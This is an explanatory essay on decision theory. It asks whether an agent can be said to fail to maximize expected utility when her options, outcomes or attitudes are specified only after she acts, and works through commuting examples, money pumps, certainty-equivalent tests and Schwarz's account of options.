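# Can an agent fail to maximize expected utility when its options and outcomes are specified only after it acts?

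## The parts of a decision problem and the ways an action can go wrong

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose rationally when the results of one's acts are uncertain. According to the theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is an average of how much she wants each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is. Economists have long used the theory to predict and explain behavior, while philosophers mostly treat it as normative, meaning that it describes how people should decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the theory predicts real choices badly in many situations, but this does not settle whether people ought to follow it.

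To apply the theory, someone has to describe the choice. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that this description may help the agent decide, or help someone else predict what she will do, and that it may also help an observer understand the act afterwards and judge whether it was rational. If her act was one with maximum expected utility, she acted rationally, even if she chose it by habit or rule of thumb without calculating.

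An observer who judges an act afterward has to specify what the agent could have done and what would have resulted. If he can specify these however he likes, he can probably find a description on which her act was the best one available, and then it is unclear what would count as failing to maximize expected utility.

### Options, states and outcomes

Ana has a job interview this morning and can get there by train or by bus. These are her options, the acts open to her when she chooses, and together they make up her menu. A state is a way the world might be, such as the train running on time, that she does not control and that helps determine the result of her act. An outcome is what results from an option in a state, which for Ana is either being on time or being late.

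The states in a decision problem must be defined so that exactly one of them obtains, and they must be independent of the acts. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the second condition with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. She divides the future into "will pass" and "won't pass", notices that she has more fun in both cases if she doesn't study, and concludes that studying is pointless. She has chosen the wrong states, because whether she passes depends partly on whether she studies.

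Outcomes must include everything that matters to the agent. Schwarz's example is a prisoner who can confess or stay silent. Whatever his partner does, confessing is better if he cares only about his own sentence, and silence is better if he wants to keep their combined sentence short. The possible sentences are the same in both cases, but the outcomes are different. Similarly, "on time" and "late" would be too coarse if Ana minded the fare or wanted a seat where she could rehearse her answers. Ana's example assumes that she cares only about being on time this morning.

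What counts as an option is less settled. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, argues that an option should contain no information the agent is unsure about. By that standard, "arrive by train at nine" is not one of Ana's options, though "set off for the train" may be.

Any description of a real choice leaves out a great deal. Savage, whose 1954 theory made tables of states and outcomes standard, wanted an outcome to cover everything that might happen to the person, and called a problem with that much detail a "grand world" problem. Thoma reports the decision theorist James Joyce's view that real agents instead solve "small world" problems, which lump many possibilities together. Ana's problem is a very small world. Joyce thinks solving a small world problem is rational to the extent that the agent has good reason to believe the full problem would have the same solution.

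### Credences, utilities and the formula

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. Together these are the agent's attitudes, and the expected utility of an option follows from them:

EU(a) = Σ P(s)·u(a,s)

The expected utility of option a is the sum of P(s)u(a,s) over all states s, where P(s) is the agent's credence in state s and u(a,s) is the utility of the outcome that option a leads to in that state.

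Ana's credence that she will be on time is 0.9 if she takes the train and 0.6 if she takes the bus. Being on time has utility 1 for her and being late has utility 0. Taking the train therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and taking the bus has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so she should take the train.

This calculation uses the chance of each outcome given the act, whereas the formula uses the probabilities of states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines expected utility in the first way and gives Savage's method for getting from one to the other: to find the probability of an outcome given an act, add up the probabilities of all the states in which the act leads to that outcome. For Ana there are four such states. If she thinks that delays on the train and on the bus have nothing to do with each other, her credences and utilities look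 like this:

| | Both on time | Only the train on time | Only the bus on time | Neither on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Utility of taking the train | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of taking the bus | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The train gets her there on time in the first two states, so its score is 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.9. The bus does so in the first and third, so its score is 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6. If she instead thought that a storm would delay both at once, her four credences would be different, but the scores would stay the same as long as the credences in the on-time states still added up to 0.9 for the train and 0.6 for the bus.

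The two ways of calculating agree if the agent's choice of act gives no evidence about which state obtains, and if the act and state together determine the outcome (or at least its probability). The standard case of disagreement is the Newcomb problem. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has filled a box or left it empty, depending on what she expected the agent to choose, so the choice is evidence about what the box contains. Ana's choice of the train gives her no evidence about whether the train is late, so this disagreement does not arise in her example.

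Because she has only two outcomes, the better option is the one more likely to get her there on time. With more outcomes, the size of the utilities matters too. Schwarz imagines someone who has found a mushroom and is 80% confident that it is edible. Eating an edible one has utility 1, eating a poisonous one −100, and going hungry −1. Eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and leaving it alone has an expected utility of −1, so leaving it is better even though the mushroom is probably edible.

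A ranking of outcomes from best to worst is therefore not enough to determine which act maximizes expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walker who gives rain a probability of 0.6. She likes being dry without an umbrella best, being dry with one next, and being wet least. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. So someone who assigned her utilities after the walk could change which act has the higher expected utility without changing her ranking. However, multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never has this effect.

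### Four verdicts on Ana

An act can be right in light of what the agent knew and wrong in light of all the facts. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* opens with an example in which rising water threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuer does not know which. He can block one shaft with sandbags. Blocking the right one saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. If he thinks the two locations equally likely and counts each life saved as one unit of utility, blocking either shaft has an expected utility of 5 and blocking neither has an expected utility of 9. Blocking neither is then the rational act, even though he knows it is not the best in light of all the facts. Expected utility theory, as Schwarz presents it, is about the first kind of rightness, and what the agent ought to believe or want is a separate question.

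With this in hand, four things that might go wrong for Ana turn out to deserve different verdicts.

She may take the bus even though she gives the train 0.9 and the bus 0.6 and wants only to be on time. This is inconsistency, a conflict between her choice and her own credences and utilities, and it is the failure that expected utility theory is meant to detect. Even if the bus arrives early and the train breaks down, she still chose the option that had the lower expected utility when she chose it.

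Or Ana takes the train and it is late, for the sort of reason she had in mind when she set her credence at 0.9 rather than 1. This is bad luck, but her decision was sound, because the calculation that favored the train included a 10% chance of being late. Schwarz gives the example of a doctor who recommends smallpox vaccination for an infant during an outbreak, knowing that the vaccine kills about one child in a million. The advice is sound even though the infant dies of the vaccine.

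In the next case, Ana takes the train, but something she never considered stops it. Suppose workmen find an unexploded wartime bomb beside the line and the police halt all traffic. This is interference, an event that stops an act from having the result it would otherwise have had. Whether it differs from bad luck depends on what Ana's remaining 10% stood for. The bomb is included if the 10% meant "late, for whatever reason", but not if it covered only the delays she had thought of, such as signal faults and crowded platforms. In that case, her credences left no room for the bomb. Schwarz allows an agent to reserve some credence for further possibilities, but then the table needs columns for them, and an agent can hardly add a column for something she has no conception of.

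The last case changes Ana's credences. She has consulted an old timetable that lists an express bus, since withdrawn, so her credence that she will arrive on time is 0.95 for the bus and 0.9 for the train. She takes the bus and is late. A false belief misled her, but her choice is consistent with her attitudes. Whether she maximized expected utility depends on what P stands for in the formula. Most expected utility theorists read it as the agent's own degree of belief, and on that reading she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that P could also be read as objective chance, or as the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. If the real chances are 0.6 for the bus and 0.9 for the train, she fails on the objective reading. On the evidential reading, the answer depends on how far she was entitled to trust the timetable.

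An onlooker could not tell all of these cases apart. He sees Ana get on a bus in the first and last, and in the other two he sees her on a train that does not arrive in time. To choose between the verdicts, he needs to know what she believed, what she wanted and which possibilities she had thought of, and he will usually have to find this out afterwards.

### The time of writing and the time of the facts

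Historians are always in this position. In 216 BC the Carthaginian general Hannibal destroyed Rome's largest field army at Cannae and then did not march on Rome. Shean (1996) reports that historians since Livy have regarded this as his best chance of a decisive victory, and have argued that a march would have forced the Romans to sue for peace. The criticism assumes that a march with some prospect of success was one of his options. Shean doubts this, according to The History Herald's *Hannibal and the Punic Wars*, because with no permanent supply base the army could not have fed its men and animals over more than 200 km without adequate preparation. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, May 15, 2026* (2026), a post on a historian's blog, adds that Hannibal would have had to leave about a dozen fortified and hostile Latin towns behind him and then conduct a long siege.

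These writers describe Hannibal's options some 2,200 years late, and any of them may be right or wrong. A fact about 216 BC, such as how much grain the army had or which towns had gone over to Carthage, would show them wrong. The date when someone writes a description is separate from the date of the facts it describes.

Analysts have described more recent battles in forms closer to the tables of decision theory. Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, analyzed two battle decisions of World War II with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. According to Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, Haywood compared the courses of action open to each side and valued the outcome he predicted, so the enemy's choices serve as the states. Cantwell drew up a similar table for the Tannenberg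 campaign of 1914, almost ninety years after it. Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, returned to Haywood's paper because facts that came out long after its publication had changed what was known about the historical case and bore on the core of the paper. Those facts could bear on Haywood's analysis only because its correctness depended on what had been true during the war.

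A later specification states the options or outcomes of a choice only after the agent has acted. Some later specifications are reconstructions, which must match the facts about the agent and the situation at the time of choice and can therefore be wrong. The others are stipulations, which no fact about that time could show to be wrong.

Suppose that Ana has taken the bus against her own attitudes, and a friend defends her that evening. He says she wanted a seat so she could rehearse, which the crowded train would not have offered. This is a reconstruction, a claim about what she wanted when she acted. It is false, since she cared only about punctuality, and a message she sent at breakfast might prove it. Now suppose the friend says instead that the outcome of her journey is to count as "arriving in the way that suited her best", whatever she thought or wanted at the time. This is a stipulation,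 and no message from that morning could refute it, because it makes no claim about her attitudes then.

A description of a decision problem can be wrong even if it is written before the agent acts. Ana could list her options before leaving home and overlook a taxi that she could easily afford. A description written afterward need not be a guess, though its author may have less evidence. Steele and Stefánsson (2015) remark in *Notes to Decision Theory* that the agent and an observer have different evidence about how the agent perceives her decision problem, since the agent can also introspect. How much evidence a reconstruction needs is a separate question from whether it can be wrong.

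An agent fails to maximize expected utility if some other option on her menu when she acts has a higher expected utility, given her credences and utilities at that time. Suppose that nobody states the menu or the outcomes until after she acts. Can she still have failed, and does the answer depend on whether the later statement reconstructs the decision problem or stipulates it? In the cases of interference and false belief, Ana may have chosen exactly as her credences and utilities required. If these are failures at all, something other than the expected utility formula must make them so. Does that also have to be in place before she acts?

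## Failure as inconsistency with a fixed rule and fixed attitudes

Ana wanted only to be on time and thought the train was more likely to get her there, but she took the bus. Whether an observer can show that she failed depends on how he knows what she wanted and believed.

He may know it independently of her choice, say because she told a friend at breakfast. Then one choice is enough to show that she failed to maximize expected utility. She took an option with an expected utility of 0.6 when her menu contained one with 0.9, and nothing she does on other mornings can change that.

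If he has no such evidence, he has to infer her attitudes from what she does. When he sees her board the bus, he can always find credences and utilities that make the bus her best option. He can keep her credences but give being late a utility of 1 and being on time a utility of 0, since she may have been hoping for an excuse not to get the job. The bus then scores 0.4 and the train 0.1. Or he can keep her utilities and change her credences to 0.36 for "only the bus on time" and 0.06 for "only the train on time". Then the bus scores 0.9 and the train 0.6. He can even give every outcome the same utility, which makes any choice from any menu optimal. So if the observer is free to pick the attitudes, a single act cannot fail to maximize expected utility.

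### What a second choice adds

An observer who infers attitudes from behavior can still find a failure if the same attitudes have to explain more than one choice. For example, Ana can go by train, bus or taxi, and picks the bus. She then learns that there are no taxis, and picks the train. Among the three options, the bus was at least as good as the train. The bus's expected utility depends on her credences and on the outcomes of taking the bus. The taxi affects neither, so the bus should still be at least as good as the train when the taxi is gone.

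Economists call this requirement property α. If an agent would be willing to take an option from a large menu, she must be willing to take it from any smaller menu that contains it. Amartya Sen has offered counterexamples in which the menu itself affects what the agent thinks of an option. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, pairs α with property β. If an agent would be willing to take either of two options from a small menu, then from any larger menu that contains the small one she must be willing to take both or neither. Thoma reports the philosopher Edward McClennen's finding that an agent who satisfies both properties chooses as if she had a single ranking of all the options and always took one of the highest-ranked options available. Expected utility theory requires more, since it also restricts how she ranks uncertain prospects, and the Allais choices seem to violate one of those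 restrictions.

In practice the observer sees only which option Ana takes. If she thinks the bus and the train equally good, she can consistently take the bus when a third option is available and the train when it isn't. Her choices conflict only if she strictly prefers the train when just those two are available, and picking it doesn't show that she does. As Thoma notes, someone can be indifferent between two options and still be disposed to pick one of them. An observer who explains every apparent conflict as a tie can end up giving all outcomes the same utility. Every option on every menu is then optimal, so no series of choices contains a failure. The test therefore needs a strict preference that the observer cannot reinterpret as indifference.

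### Paying to end up where one began

A small payment can supply that strict preference. Thoma describes someone choosing among three apartments, A, B and C, which she ranks differently in each of three respects:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | C | B | A |
| View | B | A | C |
| Commute | A | C | B |

She prefers whichever of two apartments is better in two out of three respects. She prefers B to A because it is larger and has a better view, C to B because it is larger and closer to work, and A to C because it has a better view and is closer to work. Her preferences form a cycle, so no choice from all three apartments can satisfy α. Whichever she picks, she would choose one of the others over it if only those two were available.

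Now give her apartment A and $100, and let the rental agency charge $1 for each swap. She pays $1 to move from A to B, another to move from B to C, and a third to move from C to A. She is back in apartment A with $97. If u(A, 100) is the utility of having apartment A and $100, her three choices imply that:

u(B, 99) ≥ u(A, 100)

u(C, 98) ≥ u(B, 99)

u(A, 97) ≥ u(C, 98)

Together these give u(A, 97) ≥ u(A, 100). But if she would rather have $100 than $97 in the same apartment, then u(A, 100) > u(A, 97), and no utilities can satisfy both.

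Each swap shows only that the new apartment, with a dollar less, was at least as good to her as the old one. The contradiction arises when the observer also assumes that she strictly prefers more money to less, which he did not learn from the three swaps. If he drops that assumption, he can again give every outcome the same utility, and her trip around the cycle is rational. So to find her irrational, he has to hold fixed at least one thing she wants, even if he infers everything else from her behavior.

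Philosophers call this set-up a money pump, because the agency could repeat it until she had nothing left. She might not pay a dollar for a slightly better view. But according to *Money-Pump Arguments*, anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must be willing to give up some amount for it, however small, so she can't escape by refusing to pay at all.

She can escape this version, however, if she knows about all three offers in advance and reasons backward from the last. Once in C, she would pay to return to A. So if she moves from B to C, she will end up in A with $97, and she would rather stay in B with $99. She therefore accepts the first offer and declines the second, having paid $1 for an apartment she prefers to A.

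The agency can get around this by changing the order of its offers. It first asks her to pay $1 to keep A for good. If she declines, it offers her C for nothing, and if she declines that, it offers her B for nothing. At the last step she would take B over A, so at the second step she would be choosing between C and B, and would take C. At the start, then, she is choosing between paying $1 to keep A and ending up with C. She prefers A even at that price, so she pays for an apartment that she could have kept by declining every offer. *Money-Pump Arguments* sets out this version in detail, and *Money Pump with Foresight* describes another that works despite foresight because the exploiter is persistent.

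One reply is that she could resolve at the outset to decline every offer, and stick to it. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers several versions of this reply. In one, she declines B at the last step although she still prefers it to A, which the book regards as irrational. In another, she changes her preferences when she makes the plan, so that she no longer wants B. This saves her the dollar, but having to give up her old preferences to avoid exploitation seems to confirm that something was wrong with them.

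### Evaluations that no single probability can justify

Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, test a set of evaluations, whereas a money pump needs a sequence of trades. They have in mind people who decide on behalf of others, such as fund managers and political leaders, and who may have to justify their decisions. The states and the utilities are given. For each uncertain act, the decision maker names its certainty equivalent, the sure amount she considers as good as the act. She may use any credences to defend her certainty equivalents, and she passes if a single assignment of probabilities to the states yields them all.

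For example, suppose her utility is linear in money, so each extra cent is worth the same to her. She values at $0.70 a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and at $0.50 a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. The expected value of the first bet in dollars is her credence in rain, which must then be 0.70. The expected value of the second is 1 minus that credence, which must then be 0.50. No single probability of rain fits both prices. If someone sells her both bets at those prices, she pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather.

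Gilboa and Samuelson give a general condition for figures of this kind. Let c(a) be the certainty equivalent of act a, and x(a,s) what the act pays in state s. One set of probabilities justifies all the figures if and only if there are no numbers λ(a), one for each act, such that in every state s:

Σ λ(a)·c(a) > Σ λ(a)·x(a,s)

The sums run over all the acts. Each λ(a) is the number of units of act a to buy, with negative numbers for selling. In the rain example, one unit of each bet makes the left side 1.20 and the right side 1 in both states, so her figures fail the condition. The condition is a version of the fundamental theorem of finance, which links asset prices to the absence of opportunities for riskless profit.

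With utilities fixed in this way, even a single choice can fail to maximize expected utility, although the credences are free. Suppose that blocking neither shaft would save only four of the ten trapped miners instead of nine. If the rescuer's credence that they are in shaft A is p, blocking A has an expected utility of 10p and blocking B has 10(1 − p). At least one of these is always 5 or more, while blocking neither has an expected utility of 4, so a rescuer who blocks neither has failed to maximize expected utility whatever he believed. Gilboa and Samuelson's example has the same structure. A fund manager chooses among three investments whose payoffs depend on which of two states the long-run effects of global warming bring about. One investment pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, another pays nothing in the first and 1 in the second, and the third, which she picks, pays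 0.4 in both.

The manager might reply that nobody can put a precise probability on the effects of global warming, so she considered every probability from 0.4 to 0.6 for the first state and judged each investment by its lowest expected utility in that range. By this rule, which economists call maxmin expected utility, all three investments are worth 0.4 and her choice ties for best. Whether she failed therefore depends on the rule as well as on her attitudes, since she failed by expected utility but not by maxmin.

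Some sets of evaluations are inconsistent with maxmin too. Someone who values each of the two rain bets at $0.40 can justify both values if she considers probabilities of rain from 0.4 to 0.6. The person who values them at $0.70 and $0.50 can't justify hers, because the lowest probability of rain she considers would have to be 0.70 and the highest 0.50.

Her utilities have to be fixed as well. If $0, $0.50, $0.70 and $1 have utilities of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 for her, a credence of 0.6 in rain justifies both of her original prices under ordinary expected utility. Gilboa and Samuelson acknowledge that fixing utilities completely while leaving beliefs completely free is somewhat extreme in both directions. Some beliefs would justify investing in a preemptive strike on Mars, but a real investor would not accept them as an excuse. Still, their test shows that a manager can supply her probabilities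 long after she invested and still fail, provided she can't also change the payoffs, the utilities or the figures she gave.

### If tastes can change

An observer who compares choices assumes that the same attitudes lie behind them, and on that assumption the tenant's three swaps look inconsistent. But Thoma shows that someone whose preferences are never cyclic at any one time could make the same swaps. At the first two offers, the tenant might rank C above B and B above A. By the third, she might rank A above C and C above B, and care enough about the difference to pay for it. Her desires for space, a view and a short commute need not have changed. Those desires conflict, and she might now weigh them differently.

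Piper argues in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* that no sequence of choices can show that a person's preferences violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers F to G and G to H must also prefer F to H. An observer can always infer that the person has changed their mind. For example, if a man named Cyril picks F over G, then G over H, then H over F, an observer can infer at the third choice that he now prefers H to G and G to F.

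The psychologist Ward Edwards had considered this objection in 1954 and dismissed it as a quibble. Unless experimenters assume that tastes stay constant during an experiment, he wrote, "the whole theory of choice becomes empty." Piper doubts that the objection can be rejected so quickly. Edwards is right that experimenters need the assumption, but it can still be false, since people sometimes change their minds halfway through a series of choices.

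However, whether someone changed her mind is a matter of fact. If the tenant visited apartment C between the second and third offers, found the commute worse than she had imagined, and told a friend so that evening, an observer who says her ranking changed has reconstructed her preferences from evidence. He would have been wrong if she had felt the same all day. But he is stipulating a change if his only reason is that her choices would otherwise form a cycle, and he would say the same whatever else he learned about her. The shorter the time between choices, the harder it is to believe in a change without separate evidence. For example, someone who quotes $0.70 and $0.50 for the two rain bets in the same sentence can't plausibly claim to have revised her view of the weather in between.

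### Are utilities real?

All this assumes that a person has preferences apart from her choices, and that these preferences can change or stay the same. Not everyone accepts that assumption. *Rationality* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes two views among economists. On one, rationality is only consistency of choice, and a utility function is a compact record of what a person chooses. On the other, beliefs and desires are mental states that lead to action. For example, an investor buys a share because she thinks its price will rise and wants to be richer. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) reports that most decision theorists, particularly in economics, regard utilities, and often probabilities too, as mere constructs that represent a person's preferences. They take the theory to require that her preferences satisfy certain axioms. If they do, and she acts on them, she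 behaves as if she were maximizing expected utility, whether or not utilities exist in her mind.

If utilities are only a record of choices, Ana's single choice of the bus has nothing to conflict with. What she said at breakfast would at most be one more piece of behavior. Only patterns that no utility function fits, such as the tenant's cycle, would count as failures. If utilities are mental states, Ana can want one thing and do another, so a single act can fail to maximize expected utility.

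Economists who define preference by choice value this definition because it leaves researchers little room to bring in their own assumptions about what people want. Blume and Easley also cite psychological research suggesting that people who review their decisions may have no access to the mental states that guided them. So even if Ana's desires that morning were real, her account of them that evening could be mistaken.

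If preferences are merely a record of choices, they have no implications beyond those choices. As Blume and Easley point out, if all we know is that someone chose consistently from the menus we observed, we can infer nothing about what she will choose from a new one. They think most economists assume in practice that beliefs and desires are real, because economists explain markets by people's motives. Thoma reports a related criticism from philosophers and economists that preferences are supposed to explain choices, which they could not do if they were defined as choices. The verdict that Ana was inconsistent on one occasion depends on the view that her attitudes were mental states. An observer who rejects that view needs to see more of her choices before he can criticize any of them.

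### Who has to be consistent?

Even if a person's desires are real and constant, we need a reason why she should choose consistently. The usual reason is that inconsistent choices stop her from getting what she wants. Thoma argues that this reason supports the core requirements of decision theory only for people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across menus.

The tenant ultimately wants space, a good view and a short commute. Thoma thinks we should judge whether the tenant chooses well by these desires, not by the tenant's preferences among whole apartments. The desires do not determine a single ranking of the apartments. Several rankings without a cycle would serve them equally well, since each is a reasonable way to trade a better view against a longer commute.

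The tenant can avoid losing money to the agency in two ways. She can adopt one of these rankings and keep to it, or she can keep her cyclical preferences most of the time and change them just enough to decline the last swap. Either way, she ends up with an apartment she has reason to want and wastes no money, so her desires for space, a view and a short commute give her no reason to favor the stable ranking.

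A desire to make these trade-offs in a stable way would give her a reason to keep one ranking, and a stable ranking that avoids the money pump cannot contain a cycle. Similarly, a desire for her choices to be unaffected by options she doesn't take would support α, because it would give her a reason not to switch from the bus to the train when the taxi disappears. Thoma considers such desires neither rare nor strange. But a theory about how to pursue one's ends cannot require anyone to have a particular end, so a person who lacks these desires can choose less consistently without being irrational.

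*Money-Pump Arguments* would count the tenant's last-minute change of preference as a concession that her cyclic preferences were defective. Thoma can answer that the change affects only one offer, and that the rest of the cycle may express the tenant's desires better than a ranking without cycles would. Stable preferences also have a practical advantage, since someone who doesn't know which offers are coming, or forgets which she has had, might not change her preferences in time. Thoma notes that this problem doesn't arise if the tenant knows everything in advance, as the standard argument assumes. Thoma's conclusion is therefore more secure for that idealized tenant than for a real one.

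Philosophers also disagree about whether a series of choices can be irrational when each choice was acceptable at the time. According to Thoma, many decision theorists hold that the constraints of rationality apply only at a single moment. Chrisoula Andreou needs to deny this, because her treatment of disorderly preferences requires the constraints to apply directly to the series. If they apply only at a single moment, the tenant's loss of $3 over an afternoon is not itself a failure, though it may be evidence that the tenant's preferences were defective at some moment.

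This does little to excuse Ana. Thoma's argument depends on desires that several rankings would serve equally well, but Ana had only one desire that morning, and given her credences, the train served it better.

Gilboa (2010), in *Questions in Decision Theory*, uses a definition on which a way of behaving is rational for someone if she would not wish to change it when shown an analysis of it. New facts do not count as analysis, so a gambler who regrets a losing bet only because it lost may still have been rational. If a decision theorist points out to the tenant that her preferences form a cycle, her behavior was irrational by her own standards if and only if she then wishes she had chosen differently. Watching her choose is not enough to apply this test, because someone has to explain the analysis to her and find out how she responds.

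Under Gilboa's definition, two people who give the same inconsistent answers to a questionnaire can differ in whether they are rational. Suppose a theorist explains to both of them the principle they violated. The person who understands and wants to change her answers was irrational, while the person who doesn't follow the explanation and keeps his answers was rational. Gilboa accepts this odd consequence and defends the definition as a useful way to separate mistakes that teaching could correct from behavior that will persist. Where behavior persists, he thinks theorists should change the theory.

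The analysis may come long after the act, so the test can mislead if Ana has changed in the meantime, or if choosing the bus has given her a taste for it. Suppose she has not changed. Someone shows her the two scores, 0.9 and 0.6, and she agrees that both are correct and that she wanted only to be on time, but says she would take the bus again. She was rational by Gilboa's definition, but she failed by the expected utility formula because her credences and utilities that morning favored the train.

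## When the options are listed after the act

Suppose everyone agrees about Ana's credences and utilities, but nobody lists her options until after she acts. She takes the bus, and a friend who wants to defend her then lists the bus as her only option. No option on that list has a higher expected utility, so she maximized expected utility. The friend could defend any other act the same way without changing Ana's credences or utilities.

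A critic can use the same freedom to show that Ana failed to maximize expected utility. Suppose she took the train, which has an expected utility of 0.9. The critic adds a taxi to the list, and Ana agrees that it would have had a 0.99 chance of getting her there on time. Since she cares only about punctuality, the taxi's expected utility is 0.99, so taking the train no longer maximizes expected utility. If she had taken the taxi, the critic could have added an even more reliable option, such as a police escort.

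As long as the other scores stay the same, adding options to the list can create a failure but never remove one, and the reverse is true of deleting them. Whether Ana failed therefore depends on what belongs on the list, which might be everything she was able to do, only what she knew she could do, or only what occurred to her.

### What Ana was able to do

The friend might defend his short list by saying that Ana's state of mind that morning made her certain to take the bus, so the bus was all she could do. He may be right in one sense of "can", but Schwarz argues that decision theory needs a different one. A hiker at a junction goes left or right depending on her beliefs and desires, whereas someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she believes or wants. Schwarz calls a decision available if some variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead her to make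 it, and on his account she can do whatever an available decision would bring about. If Ana had hated buses, she would have decided to take the train, and that decision would have put her on it. So the train is one of her options, even if her actual state of mind made the bus inevitable.

This definition also limits which options a critic can list. If no taxis were running that morning, no decision of Ana's would have put her in one. Schwarz points out that without such a limit, a menu could include lifting off into the sky, and people would be irrational for staying on the ground. A general skill is not enough to make an act an option. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz imagines a man lost in the woods with a map on his phone but no battery left. He knows how to navigate by phone, but it would be absurd to insist that he should do so now.

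### How to describe an option

The critic has another trick, which works even if he lists only things Ana was able to do. Suppose Ana took the train on a day when the bus happened to be on time. She could have arrived on time by bus, so the critic lists "arrive on time by bus" as one of her options. Its expected utility is 1 because the description excludes being late, so taking the train did not maximize expected utility.

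Schwarz illustrates the problem with someone who finds a shrub whose berries may be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. They are in fact blueberries, so if she ate one, she would be eating a blueberry. Her credence that a blueberry would poison her is close to zero. If "eat a blueberry" is one of her options, the danger is left out of the calculation, and this option could have the highest expected utility even if she is almost sure the berries are poisonous. Schwarz therefore wants an option to contain no information the agent is unsure of.

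She may even know that she can do something that isn't a proper option. The rescuer in the mine knows that he can block the shaft the miners are in, since he can block either shaft and they are in one of them. If "block the right shaft" were an option, its expected utility would be 10, higher than the 9 for blocking neither. Schwarz considers excluding such cases by counting something as an option only if the agent could, merely by deciding, rationally become certain that she will do it. The rescuer couldn't become certain in this way that he will block the right shaft, because he doesn't know which one it is.

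A menu must also distinguish between all the acts the agent could choose. Schwarz takes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which an experienced marksman aims at a distant target. The marksman adjusts his hold on the rifle to the wind and to what he knows about the gun, so he is in effect choosing among thousands of combinations of forces in his joints. "Shoot at the target" covers most of them, so it doesn't distinguish good choices from bad ones. Specifying the exact forces would, but he has no idea what those forces are. If someone offered him a prize for choosing one particular combination, he wouldn't know how to win it, and this would not make him irrational.

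These two demands conflict, because any description precise enough to pick out one act contains information the marksman lacks. Several philosophers have proposed that options are decisions or attempts, such as "decide to set off for the train", which Ana could do even if her legs were about to give way. Schwarz thinks this is nearly right, but "decide to shoot at the target" is as vague as "shoot at the target", and people can be unsure exactly what they have decided.

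Schwarz's own solution is to invent what he calls "virtual" options. When an agent makes a decision, she enters an internal state that controls what she does next. Schwarz's model gives each of these states its own label, which describes neither the state nor the world. The agent forms credences from experience about what will happen if she chooses a given label. He illustrates this with a robot that can send various commands to its motors. If it chooses the label for one command, it might expect to move left with probability 0.8 and stay where it is with probability 0.2. It can revise these probabilities if it learns that the floor is slippery. Once it has chosen, it is certain only of the label, which carries no information about the floor. Since every command has its own label, the menu distinguishes them all.

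Schwarz needs only that the agent's probabilities apply to his labels. He is willing to stop calling them "propositions" if someone objects that nobody can simply make up new things to believe. Another difficulty is that an option can have a label even though the agent cannot choose it. Suppose a demon will strike Ana down as soon as she is about to decide to turn left. Turning left has a label, but she cannot choose it. Schwarz excludes such cases by restricting decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions.

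Decision tables don't have to use these labels. Schwarz thinks ordinary descriptions usually do little harm, because the possibilities they leave out would rarely change which option is best. Ana's option can be described as "set off for the train", since she has no special reason to doubt that she can do that. But "arrive on time by bus" is an inadequate description of her other option, because it leaves out the possibility that the bus would be late, which was her reason for taking the train.

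### Options that Ana overlooked

Now suppose a taxi was waiting around the corner and Ana had the money to take it, but she took the train. She could have taken the taxi, but whether she failed to maximize expected utility depends on what she knew.

If she didn't know the taxi was there, the observer should describe her option as "walk around the corner and look for a taxi". Suppose her credence in finding one was 0.05, and she would have been late if she had looked and found none. The walk then has an expected utility of about 0.05, and the train has 0.9. So the observer can leave the walk on her menu and still find that she chose correctly, because her credences already reflect her ignorance. (This assumes that she had some conception of taxis.)

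Suppose instead that Ana knew about the taxi and would have given it a 0.99 chance of getting her there on time, but didn't think of it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats such cases as mistakes. Its examples are someone who goes to the shop and forgets to buy soap, and someone who walks along a highway because it doesn't occur to him that he could go through the park. Buying the soap and walking through the park were both available, and each was better by the person's own beliefs and desires. By this standard, the taxi is one of Ana's options whether or not she thought of it.

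According to the textbook, a person doesn't have to consider all his options to be rational, since taking the best one out of habit is rational too. On the way to the shop, he could at any moment turn around, start running, check his shoelaces or hum the national anthem, and he can't consider all of these.

Considering one's options is itself an option, and often a poor one. If Ana would miss the train by listing every way to travel, making the list has a lower expected utility than setting off at once. This may be a good reason not to search for alternatives, but it doesn't lower the expected utility of the taxi.

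Economists who study attention are more lenient. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) follow the game theorist Robert Aumann in saying that someone who picks the best option she notices, but misses a better one, is still rational, or at least boundedly rational, given her limited information about what was available. That is plainly right if she had no way of knowing about the taxi. If she knew about it and forgot, she made the best choice among the options she had in mind, but she still failed to maximize expected utility over all the options available to her.

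### When the menu changes an option

Property α requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen when other options are removed. In Amartya Sen's two famous counterexamples, adding an option changes what the agent thinks of the others, but adding the taxi did not change what Ana thought of the train or the bus.

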